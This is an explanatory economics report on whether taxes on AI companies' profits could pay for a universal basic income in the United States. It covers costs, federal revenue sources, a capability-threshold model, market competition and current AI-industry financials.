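# Paying for a government dole from AI profits, and what happens if AI firms will not pay tax

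## What a dole would cost and what pays for government now

A dole funded from AI profits is a proposed response to people losing paid work to artificial intelligence. The state would tax the companies that earn money from AI and use the proceeds to pay the public a dole, which is a regular cash payment that does not depend on having a job. A universal basic income is a dole that goes to everyone, rich or poor. The taxed companies, called AI firms here, include the developers of AI models and the businesses that supply the chips and data centers the models run on.

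Suppose the United States decides to send every adult $1,000 a month and fund the payments from AI firms' profits. The firms may arrange their accounts to show little taxable profit, warn that they will build their next data center elsewhere, or refuse to pay. Even if they cooperate, their profits may not cover the payments.

### Who has proposed it

Much of the support for the idea comes from people who run AI firms. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI would shift power from labor to capital and leave most people worse off unless policy changed. He wanted to tax companies and land, the two assets he expected would then hold most of the value. Each year, large companies would pay about 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay about 2.5% of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute both.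 He thought that within a decade it could pay each American adult $13,500 a year.

He now favors "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed sum of money, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals that included taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor, and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to seed. The fund would distribute its returns directly to citizens, Fortune (2026) reported. Elon Musk has called for "universal high income" checks from the federal government, arguing that robots will raise output so much that the payments will not cause inflation.

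Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was more conditional in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He asked first for better statistics on AI job losses, and then for incentives that keep people in work: insurance that tops up the pay of workers who have to take a worse job, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and grants for training. He thought long-term income support was likely to be necessary for a significant fraction of the workforce only if AI permanently drives down the demand for labor. A universal basic income could then draw on taxes on "relevant companies" or on a higher tax on capital gains, the increase in value of shares and other assets when their owners sell them. He did not say which companies are relevant or what rate they should pay. On whether the state could afford such an income, he wrote only that "fast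 economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity." The tax base is what the state taxes, such as wages, profits or sales.

His company gave more detail in the same month. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) reserved a basic income for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It listed possible sources of revenue for that case, including a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes and levies on the use of AI, but said it was not yet ready to advocate any of them. It also said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", without giving a figure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page that accompanies the framework, Anthropic pledged $350 million, but for policy research and a fellowship program. That sum would fund a dole of $1,000 a month for every American adult for less than an hour.

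### Gross cost and net cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $3.24 trillion. Gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year, was $33.06 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The dole would take just under a tenth of that. Corporate earnings across all industries were $4.42 trillion, so funding the dole from profits alone would take almost three quarters of them, at a time when they are unusually high.

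That is the gross cost, the total of the checks. The net cost is lower, partly because the dole can replace money that some recipients already get from the state. If someone gives up $5,000 a year in cash benefits for the dole, public spending rises by $7,000. The state can also tax the dole back from people who do not need it. With an extra income tax of 20% on all other income, someone who earns $60,000 would receive $12,000 and pay $12,000, at no net cost to the state. Someone who earns $30,000 would come out $6,000 ahead, and someone who earns $150,000 would pay $18,000 more than they receive.

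A dole paid only to 30 million adults without work would cost even less, at $360 billion, or about 1.1% of GDP. Defenders of a basic income can fairly object when critics treat the gross cost as the burden on taxpayers.

The net cost depends on wages. The worker on $60,000 adds nothing to it because the state recovers the whole dole from their pay. If that worker loses the job to AI and finds no other, the state recovers nothing and the net cost of the payment rises from zero to $12,000. A narrow dole also costs more as jobs disappear, because each lost job adds a claimant. The more work AI replaces, the closer the net cost comes to the gross cost, unless the state can recover the money from whoever receives the income once paid as wages.

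### What pays for the government now

Existing taxes have the same weakness. Anton Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.) Payroll taxes, which employers and employees pay on wages, bring in about 36% of federal tax revenue. The individual income tax brings in another 49%. About four fifths of that, or 39% of federal tax revenue, comes from wages and retirement income, which brings labor's total to 75%. The rest of the individual income tax comes from business and investment income. All other taxes bring in the remaining 15% of federal tax revenue, including customs duties and the corporate income tax, which is the obvious way to tax AI profits.

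So automation can reduce revenue while increasing the number of people who need support. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has pointed out that the tax system even rewards automation, since a company that replaces an employee with a machine no longer owes payroll tax on the job. He therefore wants to tax AI providers, but he would spend the proceeds on creating jobs and is wary of a basic income.

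How much tax revenue the government loses when AI replaces an employee depends on what happens to the money the employer saves. An unmarried employee with a salary of $60,000 owes roughly $5,000 in federal income tax. Employer and employee also each pay 7.65% in payroll tax, or $9,180 together, so the government collects about $14,000. If an AI system does the work instead, the employer saves the salary and its own half of the payroll tax, $64,590 in all. If all of that became taxable profit, either for the employer or for the firm that supplies the AI, the federal corporate tax of 21% would raise about $13,600, nearly as much as before. The government loses more when the saving goes to customers as lower prices, when deductions shelter the profit, or when the profit is reported in another country. Anthropic says in its framework that effective tax rates, meaning the tax actually paid as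 a share of income, are substantially higher on labor than on capital, so a shift of income from labor to capital leaves the state with "a shrinking share of a growing economy".

Some shift of this kind is under way, whatever its cause. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the sum of all the pay, profits and other income that production generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it measures the share differently, but that figure is also a record low. Each percentage point of gross domestic income that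 moves from pay to other income is about $330 billion a year.

Neither figure shows that workers earn less than before. Pay can rise while its share of output falls, if profits rise faster. EconoTimes reported that corporate earnings grew 23% over the year, while GDP grew 6% before adjusting for inflation. The figures also don't show that AI caused the decline. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, told EconoTimes that companies had kept a larger share of output because of weaker unions, market dominance, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and cheaper borrowing; he did not list AI among the causes. The labor share is better evidence of how exposed the federal budget is than of what AI has done so far.

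Amodei relies on growth, and *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Karen Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how several AI scenarios would affect the federal budget, using Congressional Budget Office projections. In the mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for thirty years, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% larger than it would have been. Revenue grows too, but as a share of GDP it rises by only 0.14 percentage points. A dole that costs 9.8% of GDP would cost about 8.4% of the larger economy, so this growth would not come close to paying for it.

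The budget as a whole does improve in this scenario, with federal debt ending up lower by 39% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of those 39 points to public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and 2 to higher revenue. Social Security, for example, raises the pensions of people already retired only in line with prices. The gain comes largely from letting beneficiaries fall behind workers, which makes it an odd way to fund a new benefit.

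Amodei has much faster growth in mind than half a point a year, so these numbers do not refute him. They do show that without new taxes, revenue grows only about as fast as the economy, even in the favorable case where wages share in the gains. In the most drastic of the four scenarios, productivity growth is a full point faster, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the population. A dole is meant for conditions like these, in which the taxes that now supply three quarters of federal revenue would collect nothing from the growth. Amodei is right that growth creates something to tax, but under present law the government would tax most of it lightly.

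### How a tax on profit works

A corporate income tax starts from a company's revenue. The company subtracts the deductions that the law allows, such as wages, electricity, interest on loans and the wearing out of its equipment, and pays the tax rate on what remains:

tax = rate × (revenue − deductions)

Corporate tax applies to profit as the law defines it, so even a very large firm with useful products can have no taxable profit. An AI firm with revenue of $100 billion and deductions of $80 billion has a taxable profit of $20 billion and, at 21%, owes $4.2 billion. If its deductions were $105 billion, it would owe nothing.

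Profit has two parts, and tax affects them differently. The normal return is the profit an investment must earn to be worth making, given its risk. Economic rent is any profit above that.

Suppose an AI firm is considering two projects, each of which needs $100 million of computing equipment that lasts one year, and its investors require a return of at least 8%. The first project would bring in $130 million. Of the $30 million profit, $8 million is normal return and $22 million is rent. The second would bring in $108 million, just enough to satisfy investors. If the firm deducts the cost of the equipment as it wears out, a 21% tax takes $6.3 million from the first project, which still returns 23.7%. The tax would take about $1.7 million from the second, cutting its return to 6.3%, so the firm does not go ahead with it and the government collects nothing from it.

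The result changes if the law permits expensing, which means deducting the whole cost in the year of the investment. The deduction saves the firm $21 million of tax on its other profits, so it puts in only $79 million of its own. A year later it pays 21% of everything the project brings in. The second project leaves it with $85.3 million, exactly 8% more than the $79 million it put in, and the firm goes ahead. On the first project the government gives up $21 million and collects $27.3 million a year later. Allowing 8% for the wait, it is ahead by $4.6 million, which is 21% of the $22 million of rent. In effect the government has become a silent partner, with a 21% stake in the cost and the same stake in the proceeds. (The firm must have other profits from which to deduct the cost. A young company with nothing but losses has to wait for the benefit.)

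Korinek and Lockwood recommend a corporate tax along these lines, with deductions for depreciation and interest so that it exempts the normal return and taxes the excess. They expect rents in an AI economy to come from land, rights to radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits in markets dominated by a few firms. They concede that telling rent from normal return is difficult in practice. The state can tax the rent in AI profits heavily without losing investment, but that rent disappears when AI firms compete hard with one another, and a dole funded from it would lose that revenue.

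### From AI output to public money

The amount available for a dole is the product of three factors:

funds for a dole = AI output × share that is profit × public capture rate

AI output is the value that AI adds to the economy in a year. The public capture rate is the share of AI-generated capital income that reaches the state through taxes, fees, shareholdings or any other route. Revenue is AI output multiplied by the profit share and the capture rate, so a large value for one cannot make up for a value near zero in another. If AI output is $5 trillion, 40% of it is profit, and the state captures 20% of that profit, the state receives $400 billion. This is about an eighth of the $3.24 trillion that the universal version needs. Even a 100% capture rate would not close the gap, because the total profit is only $2 trillion.

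AI may raise output less than expected. Dynan and colleagues say that public resistance could slow its spread, and they cite evidence that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite a series of major new technologies. If AI has only a modest effect on output, it will probably also eliminate fewer jobs, which would reduce the need for a dole. The danger is that AI replaces workers without making the economy much richer.

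The profit share can fail to raise much money even when output is high. If several firms sell AI of similar quality, competition pushes prices down toward cost, and customers get the gain. This is no loss to society, and a consumption tax can still reach some of the gain, which is one reason Korinek and Lockwood want consumption taxes to raise more of the revenue. But cheap services are little help to a person with no income. Profit may also go to firms outside the AI industry. When an insurer replaces its claims staff with a cheap AI service, the insurer may keep most of the saving, and a tax on AI firms alone would miss it. Korinek and Lockwood also raise a more remote possibility, that AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly all the surplus, so output grows rapidly but there is little taxable profit.

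A firm can lawfully reduce the capture rate through deductions and through profit shifting, which means arranging a group's accounts so that profit appears in low-tax countries. It can also threaten to withhold investment to obtain a lower tax rate, or refuse to pay what it owes and leave the state to enforce the debt. The state can also fail to pass the tax, or pass it and spend the money on something other than a dole.

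## How much AI profit a dole would need

The taxable profit that AI firms would have to earn to fund a dole equals its cost divided by the tax rate on profit. A universal dole of $1,000 a month costs $3.24 trillion a year. At the federal rate of 21%, AI firms would have to earn $15.4 trillion of taxable profit a year, which is 47% of current GDP. At a rate of 33%, they would have to earn $9.8 trillion, or 30% of GDP.

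All American corporations together earn far less than that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the official figures. BEA's *Corporate Profits* gives an annual rate of $4.71 trillion for the second quarter of 2026. Profits then rose by another $206 billion in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which brings them to about $4.92 trillion. (The $4.42 trillion that EconoTimes reported is a different measure of earnings.) AI firms alone would have to earn three times as much as every corporation in the country earns now, or twice as much at the 33% rate. Smaller doles need less:

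| Dole | Yearly cost | Profit needed at 21% | Profit needed at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.24 trillion | $15.4 trillion (3.1 times current profits) | $9.8 trillion (2.0 times) |
| 5% of GDP, or about $510 a month for every adult | $1.65 trillion | $7.9 trillion (1.6 times) | $5.0 trillion (1.0 times) |
| $1,000 a month for 30 million adults without work | $0.36 trillion | $1.7 trillion (0.35 times) | $1.1 trillion (0.22 times) |

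The government already spends the tax revenue from today's profits, so the profits in the table have to be new ones. Raising the rate from 21% to 33% on existing profits would bring in at most $590 billion more, less than a fifth of the cost of the universal dole. It would probably bring in much less, because BEA's profit figure differs from taxable profit. The figure includes the profits of companies that pay no corporate tax because their owners pay individual income tax on those profits instead. It also spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, while tax law may let companies deduct that cost immediately.

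New profit can come from growth or from income that now goes to someone else. If every dollar of new output became AI profit and nobody else's income fell, the economy would have to grow by 47% to supply $15.4 trillion. BEA reported that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. At that pace, that growth would take about nine years, or nearly sixteen if only half of the new output became AI profit.

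If the economy did not grow, most of the profit would have to come out of wages. Employees' pay and benefits are roughly $16 trillion a year, and almost all of that would have to become AI profit. The government would then lose most of its labor taxes, which supply three quarters of its revenue, and would have to replace them before it could pay for a dole.

### How capable AI would have to be

Economists often model automation by dividing production into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. A recent extension adds a number for AI capability and calculates how high it must rise before the state can fund a dole. Economists can use the result to test which conditions matter, but not to forecast when AI will reach that level.

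The first step is to work out what share of the economy's income goes to capital, meaning the machines, chips and other equipment that do the automated tasks:

capital share = (γα)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ)

Running costs use up part of that income, and the state captures a fraction of the rest. As a share of GDP, the state receives:

revenue share = Θ × (1 − c) × capital share

The state can pay for the dole when the revenue share is at least B/Y, the cost of the dole as a share of GDP. Solving for γ gives the capability threshold:

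required γ = [ (B/Y) / (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ)) ]^σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| γ | AI's productivity on the tasks that machines can do, relative to today's automation | 1 today |
| α | share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | elasticity of substitution between automated capital and labor | 0.66 |
| A | general productivity of the economy | about 1.07 |
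| κ | capital stock divided by yearly output | about 3.3 |
| Θ | public capture rate | 0.145 |
| c | share of capital income that goes on running costs | 0.60 |
| B/Y | cost of the dole as a share of GDP | 0.11 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers switch between machines and people when the relative cost of the two changes. With an elasticity of 0.66, producers raise the ratio of machines to labor by about 6.6% when labor becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines. A value below 1 means machines and people mostly complement each other, so having more of one makes the other more valuable.

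The value of κ comes from saving. Each year the economy invests 22% of its output, productivity grows by 1.1%, and 5.6% of the capital stock wears out. At those rates the capital stock settles at 0.22 / (0.011 + 0.056), or about 3.3 years' worth of output.

The 14.5% capture rate is an estimate of the effective federal corporate tax rate. The running costs cover computing, energy, safety work and compliance, and are the least certain figure in the table. The dole is $12,000 a year for each adult, which comes to 11% of GDP here rather than 9.8% because the calculation uses the smaller GDP of 2024.

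With these values, capital's share of output at today's capability is 14%. The fraction inside the brackets is 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.14), or about 13.5, and 13.5 to the power 0.66 is 5.6. So AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive on automatable tasks as today's automation. This threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 for running costs between 50% and 75%. With a capture rate of 33%, it falls to 3.2.

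These results can be rescaled for a different dole because the capability threshold is proportional to B/Y raised to the power σ. Cutting the dole from 11% of GDP to 5% multiplies it by 0.45, which multiplies the threshold by 0.45^0.66, or 0.59. The threshold therefore falls by only about 40%, from 5.6 to 3.3 at the current capture rate and from 3.2 to 1.9 at a capture rate of 33%.

### A limit on what the state can collect

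With today's capture rate and running costs of 60%, no level of AI capability would pay for a dole of 11% of GDP. Even if capital earned 100% of output, the state would receive 14.5% of the 40% left after running costs, which is 5.8% of GDP, or about half the cost of the dole. To fund all of it, capital would have to earn 190% of output, which is impossible. The threshold formula still gives a capability level of 5.6 because it does not limit capital's share to 100%.

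At a capture rate of 33%, the state could collect up to 13.2% of GDP, but it could fund the larger dole only once capital earned 83% of output. The economy is a long way from that point, because employees' pay and benefits still take about half of GDP. A dole of 5% of GDP is easier to fund: capital would have to earn 86% of output at the current capture rate, or 38% at a capture rate of 33%.

The lowest capture rate that could fund the larger dole is 27.5%. National corporate tax rates are a rough guide to which countries might reach it. The rates in the United Arab Emirates (9%), Singapore (17%), Sweden (20.6%) and Norway (22%) are too low. Japan's rate of 29.7% would be enough if capital earned 93% of output. Tax rates understate what Singapore and Abu Dhabi can capture, though, because both also receive income from large public investments.

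Lower running costs would help fund a dole as much as higher taxes would. If running costs were 20% of capital income instead of 60%, the state could collect up to 11.6% of GDP at the current capture rate. Deducting 60% may also be too much, because much of what an AI developer spends on running its models is revenue for electricity suppliers, chipmakers and data center owners, and the state can tax their profits too.

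### Nationalization and market concentration

Raising the capture rate from 14.5% to 33% lowers the calculated threshold from 5.6 to 3.2. Raising it to 100%, through full nationalization, lowers the threshold only to about 1.6. The gain is smaller because the AI income needed is a fixed cost divided by the capture rate. Halving that income means doubling the rate, which takes 10 more percentage points for a state that captures 10% of AI income and 50 more for a state that captures 50%.

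If AI income stays the same, the 80th percentage point of capture brings the state as much money as the 15th. However, each further point makes a smaller reduction in how capable AI must become before it can fund the dole. The case for stopping at about a third depends more on how investors and managers would respond to a higher rate, which the formula leaves out.

The model also has a version for markets with few competitors. Firms in such markets hold back supply to keep prices above cost, and the pure profit they earn this way is economic rent. Rent's share of output is θ/ε. Here θ is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly, 0.25 for four equal firms and 0.1 for ten. The percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1% is ε.

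If ε is 1, four equal AI firms earn pure profit worth 25% of output. The state can tax that profit as well as ordinary capital income, so AI does not need to be as capable to fund the dole. At a capture rate of 33%, the threshold falls from 3.2 to about 2.6 with four firms and to about 3.0 with ten. Most of the advantage disappears as a market goes from one firm to a handful, so the difference between ten firms and twenty-five has little effect on funding.

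Even in a concentrated market, the same limit on what the state can collect applies, so capital income and pure profit together must still reach 83% of output. The pure profit comes from customers, many of whom would be living on the dole. They would pay higher prices, and the state would return part of the markup to them while shareholders kept the rest. If competition removes these profits, the state would have to rely more on other taxes, such as a consumption tax.

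### Tasks, saving and tax avoidance

The calculation holds α, the share of tasks that machines can do, at 42%. This is a severe restriction, because much of AI's progress consists of taking on tasks that only people could do before. The threshold is inversely proportional to α, so if AI could do 84% of tasks, the threshold at a capture rate of 33% would be 1.6 instead of 3.2. New kinds of work for people would lower α and raise the threshold.

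It also assumes that saving stays at 22% of output, however heavily the state taxes the returns. If the tax reduced saving by a third, the economy would have less capital. Scarcer capital earns a larger share of output, so the threshold would fall to 2.8. The dole would then be easier to fund as a share of GDP, but GDP would be smaller, so 11% of it would pay for smaller checks.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in skill and wealth, choose how much to save, and cannot insure themselves against losing the value of their skills. He compares the economy after it has fully adjusted to automation with the same economy without automation.

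In his adverse scenario, automation displaces many low-skilled workers and makes it harder for them to move into skilled work. The profits go to few owners, and existing equipment becomes obsolete so quickly that about 18% of the capital stock wears out each year instead of 6%. Capital and household consumption both end up lower than they would have been without automation, but they end up higher if productivity gains are larger, obsolescence is slower and ownership is broader.

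Bayraktar chose the adverse assumptions as a stress test, not as a forecast. He compares the two scenarios with US data on AI adoption, investment, pay, share ownership and household spending, and places the current economy near the boundary between them. If he is right, the capital that a dole would depend on could shrink as AI spreads, even without a new tax to discourage saving.

The most doubtful assumption for a tax on AI firms is that the capture rate stays where the state sets it. The 33% in these calculations is the share of profit the state actually collects, not the legal tax rate. If AI firms lawfully keep a third of their profit out of the tax base, the state needs a rate of about 50% on the rest to collect 33% of the total. A rate that high would give firms a stronger reason to shelter more profit, and it might deter some investment. The calculations show what a 33% capture rate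 would pay for, but they don't show that a government could achieve it.

### Whether AI capability can be measured this way

Nobody can currently measure γ. Measuring it would require data on how much automated equipment each industry uses on tasks that machines can do, how much it produces with that equipment, and how both change when the industry adopts AI. No statistical agency publishes these figures, so the calculation sets today's value at 1.

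Tests of AI systems are a poor guide to how much companies can produce with them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A model that can complete an eight-hour task is more capable than a predecessor limited to one-hour tasks, but it won't necessarily give a company eight times as much output from the same equipment. The newer model may cost more to run, and the company may need people to check its work.

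A more basic problem with γ is that when machines and people complement each other, as they do at an elasticity of 0.66, better machines normally reduce the share of income that goes to capital. As machine work becomes abundant, the tasks that still need people limit production, and pay for those tasks rises. For example, a hospital with instant diagnosis still needs nurses, and may need more of them.

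Capital's share rises with γ in the threshold model because γ multiplies α, the weight of automated tasks in production, rather than the output of each machine. Oddly, this means the economy's output falls by more than a third if γ doubles while the amounts of capital and labor stay the same. If γ multiplied the output of each machine instead, making AI 3.2 times as productive would cut capital's share from 14% to about 8%, given the same ratio of capital to output, and leave the state with less to tax.

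The figures of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore weak guides to how capable AI has to become. The revenue equation is more reliable because it does not contain γ and depends only on the capture rate, the running costs and capital's share of income. Statistical agencies estimate capital's share, but they do not report how much of it comes from AI. Whether AI can support a dole depends on how far capital's share rises, and greater capability does not automatically raise it.

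### Whether a basic income stays affordable

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines what happens when capital's share approaches 100%. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Its framework has three inputs, which are physical capital, human cognitive work and AI software. Physical capital includes chips, robots, and ordinary buildings and equipment. It always needs instructions from people or software, and neither physical capital nor instructions can produce much alone.

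If AI remains a tool that people use, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. The same is true in the long run if AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others. Workers move into the tasks that still need them, and their pay rises because those tasks limit total output. AI software's share of income may rise for a while, but it eventually falls toward zero.

Transformative AI changes the outcome because people are no longer essential to any task. Developers can copy software onto whatever hardware is available, so software becomes plentiful and hardware becomes the limit on growth. As that happens, labor's share of income falls toward zero and physical capital's share rises toward 100%. AI software's share may jump at first, but it then falls toward zero too.

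That affects which AI firms to tax. The companies that develop models might earn large profits during the transition, but in the long run most of the income would go to the owners of chips, data centers and robots. Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models, could reduce inequality in the short run but would become irrelevant as software's share of income shrank. A basic income funded by a tax on capital could last, provided the payment rises with capital income.

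They give no figures for what such an income would cost or what tax rate it would need, but the revenue equation allows a rough estimate. Ignoring running costs, a dole of 11% of GDP would take 22% of capital income if capital earned half of GDP, and just over 11% if capital earned almost all of it. By this estimate, the dole becomes easier to afford as capital's share rises, but the same tax would also have to replace the labor taxes that now fund the rest of the government.

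The calculation is also optimistic about how heavily capital's income can be taxed. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market structure and household preferences unspecified, so their framework cannot show how much of that income would be economic rent. If many companies can build data centers and robots, much of it may be normal return, and a heavy tax on that return would slow construction of the hardware that growth depends on. Growiec and colleagues also note that owners would have an incentive to move capital abroad, so a basic income would probably need international coordination.

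Even if there is enough money to pay for it, the dole may not keep up with the economy. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and that capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for one that rises more slowly than their own income. Suppose Congress raises the $1,000 a month only in line with prices, the number of adults stays the same, and the economy grows by 4.3% a year. After ten years the dole would cost 6.4% of GDP instead of 9.8%. It would be much easier to fund, but recipients could buy no more with it than they could at the start.

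## Whether AI profits would last

Competition could pass most of the gain from AI to customers, leaving AI firms with little profit to tax even in a fast-growing economy. Suppose an AI service checks legal contracts at a cost of $20 each, including a normal return on its equipment. Anything it charges above that is economic rent. Nobody would pay $100 for a check, but each dollar off that price adds a million sales a year. A seller with no competitors would earn the most by charging $60, selling 40 million checks a year and collecting $40 of rent on each.

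Suppose three firms now sell the service. If each has only enough computing power for 20 million checks, the price settles at $40, because at that price customers want exactly the 60 million checks the firms can supply. If computing power is plentiful, each firm can take its rivals' customers by undercutting them, and the price falls further, say to $25.

| | One seller | Three sellers short of computing power | Three sellers with plenty of it |
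|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $60 | $40 | $25 |
| Checks sold in a year | 40 million | 60 million | 75 million |
| Rent | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.375 billion |
| Tax on the rent at 21% | $336 million | $252 million | $79 million |
| Customers' gain | $0.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.8 billion |

With plenty of computing power, customers and sellers together gain a third more than with a single seller, but the state collects less than a quarter as much tax. Customers spend less in total, although they buy nearly twice as many checks. If the customers are companies, some of their gain may show up in their taxable profits. But a householder who would have paid $80 and gets the service for $25 is $55 better off and does not report that gain on a tax return.

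In this example, whether sellers can expand matters more than how many there are. The earlier calculation of rent from market shares assumes that firms hold back supply, as in the middle column. If three firms can all expand, the state may get much less.

### Who earns the profits now

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earns very large profits, while the two best-known developers of AI models lose money. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That was 56% of its $115.8 billion in revenue, $107.6 billion of which came from data centers.

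Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and still made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) took these figures from the company's stock market filing for *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The loss includes a charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. (Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

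The cost of computing is a more lasting problem. It rose from 48% to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). Revenue grew by $5.4 billion that quarter, and these percentages imply that about four fifths of the increase went on computing.

OpenAI is further from profit. It lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but revenue grew faster. The $10.9 billion figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

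Cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out computing power, sit between the chipmaker and the developers. The largest ones bought $60.1 billion of data center products from Nvidia in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. At that rate, they would spend about $240 billion a year on Nvidia's products alone, before the cost of buildings and power. Unlike the developers, the cloud companies have large profits from older businesses to pay for this.

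So a tax on the profits of model developers would raise almost nothing today. A tax on chip profits would raise much more, but still little compared with the cost of a universal dole. At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia earns about $261 billion a year after tax. Taking all of it would cover 8% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month, or 73% if only the 30 million adults without work received the money. A further 21% tax on Nvidia's after-tax profit would raise $55 billion, about 15% of the cost of paying only adults without work.

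Nvidia's profit also depends on how fast its customers are building data centers. Its data center revenue in the quarter was four times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. This comparison is rough, because Nvidia has many other customers and its chips stay in use for years, but customers are clearly spending much of this money before earning the income it is meant to produce. If that income is lower than they expect, they will order fewer chips.

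Chip orders could fall even if AI succeeds. Suppose customers own $800 billion of chips, a quarter of which wear out each year, and they want 25% more capacity. They buy $200 billion of chips to replace old ones and $200 billion to expand. Once they have enough capacity, they buy only replacements, so chip sales halve even though people use as much AI as before.

A tax written for one type of AI firm could therefore lose its base as profit moves to other firms in the supply chain. A tax on all corporate profit would still cover it. Bunn and Muresiano (2026), of the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, argue for such broad taxes in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*. They note that AI companies' high share prices do not yet reflect taxable profits, though investors who sell their shares may owe tax on the gain. A token tax would apply to developers even while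 they lose money, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token use, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports. But developers would have to pay it out of thin margins or pass it on to customers.

### What could reduce or protect the profits

Prices are already falling. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. Dina reports that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's revenue grow again. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan attributes the fall largely to expensive computing, but price cuts contributed too. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, the margin would have been about 18%. But they might have bought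 less at those prices, and one quarter at one company is weak evidence of a trend.

Developers have to keep spending to stay ahead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to twelve months. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $8 billion above its running costs in the first year. Those earnings would total $16 billion over the model's life if they halved every year, but only $10.7 billion, barely more than the development cost, if they halved every six months. A tax office looking only at the first year's $8 billion could mistake the recovery of past spending for rent.

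Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten the lead further. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price stays near the cost of running it. How much more a developer can charge for its own model depends on how much better or easier to use it is. PitchBook says open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have narrowed the gap on benchmarks.

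Chips lose value as better ones appear, and Nvidia is already shipping a new generation, Vera Rubin, to several cloud companies. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on chips and earns $9 billion a year from them before counting their loss of value. If the chips last six years, they lose $5 billion in value each year and the company makes a profit of $4 billion. If they last three years, they lose $10 billion in value each year and the company loses $1 billion. Nvidia benefits when chips become outdated, because its customers order new ones.

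A shortage of computing power helps AI profits last, because developers cannot all expand and undercut one another, but much of the resulting rent goes to whoever supplies the computing power. Anthropic says in its filing that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under multi-year contracts, and Makhana Mornings reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-notice computing power in the quarter. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. The company expects 71% to 72% next quarter, but on its revenue forecast of $130 billion, gross profit would still rise from about $87 billion to $93 billion.

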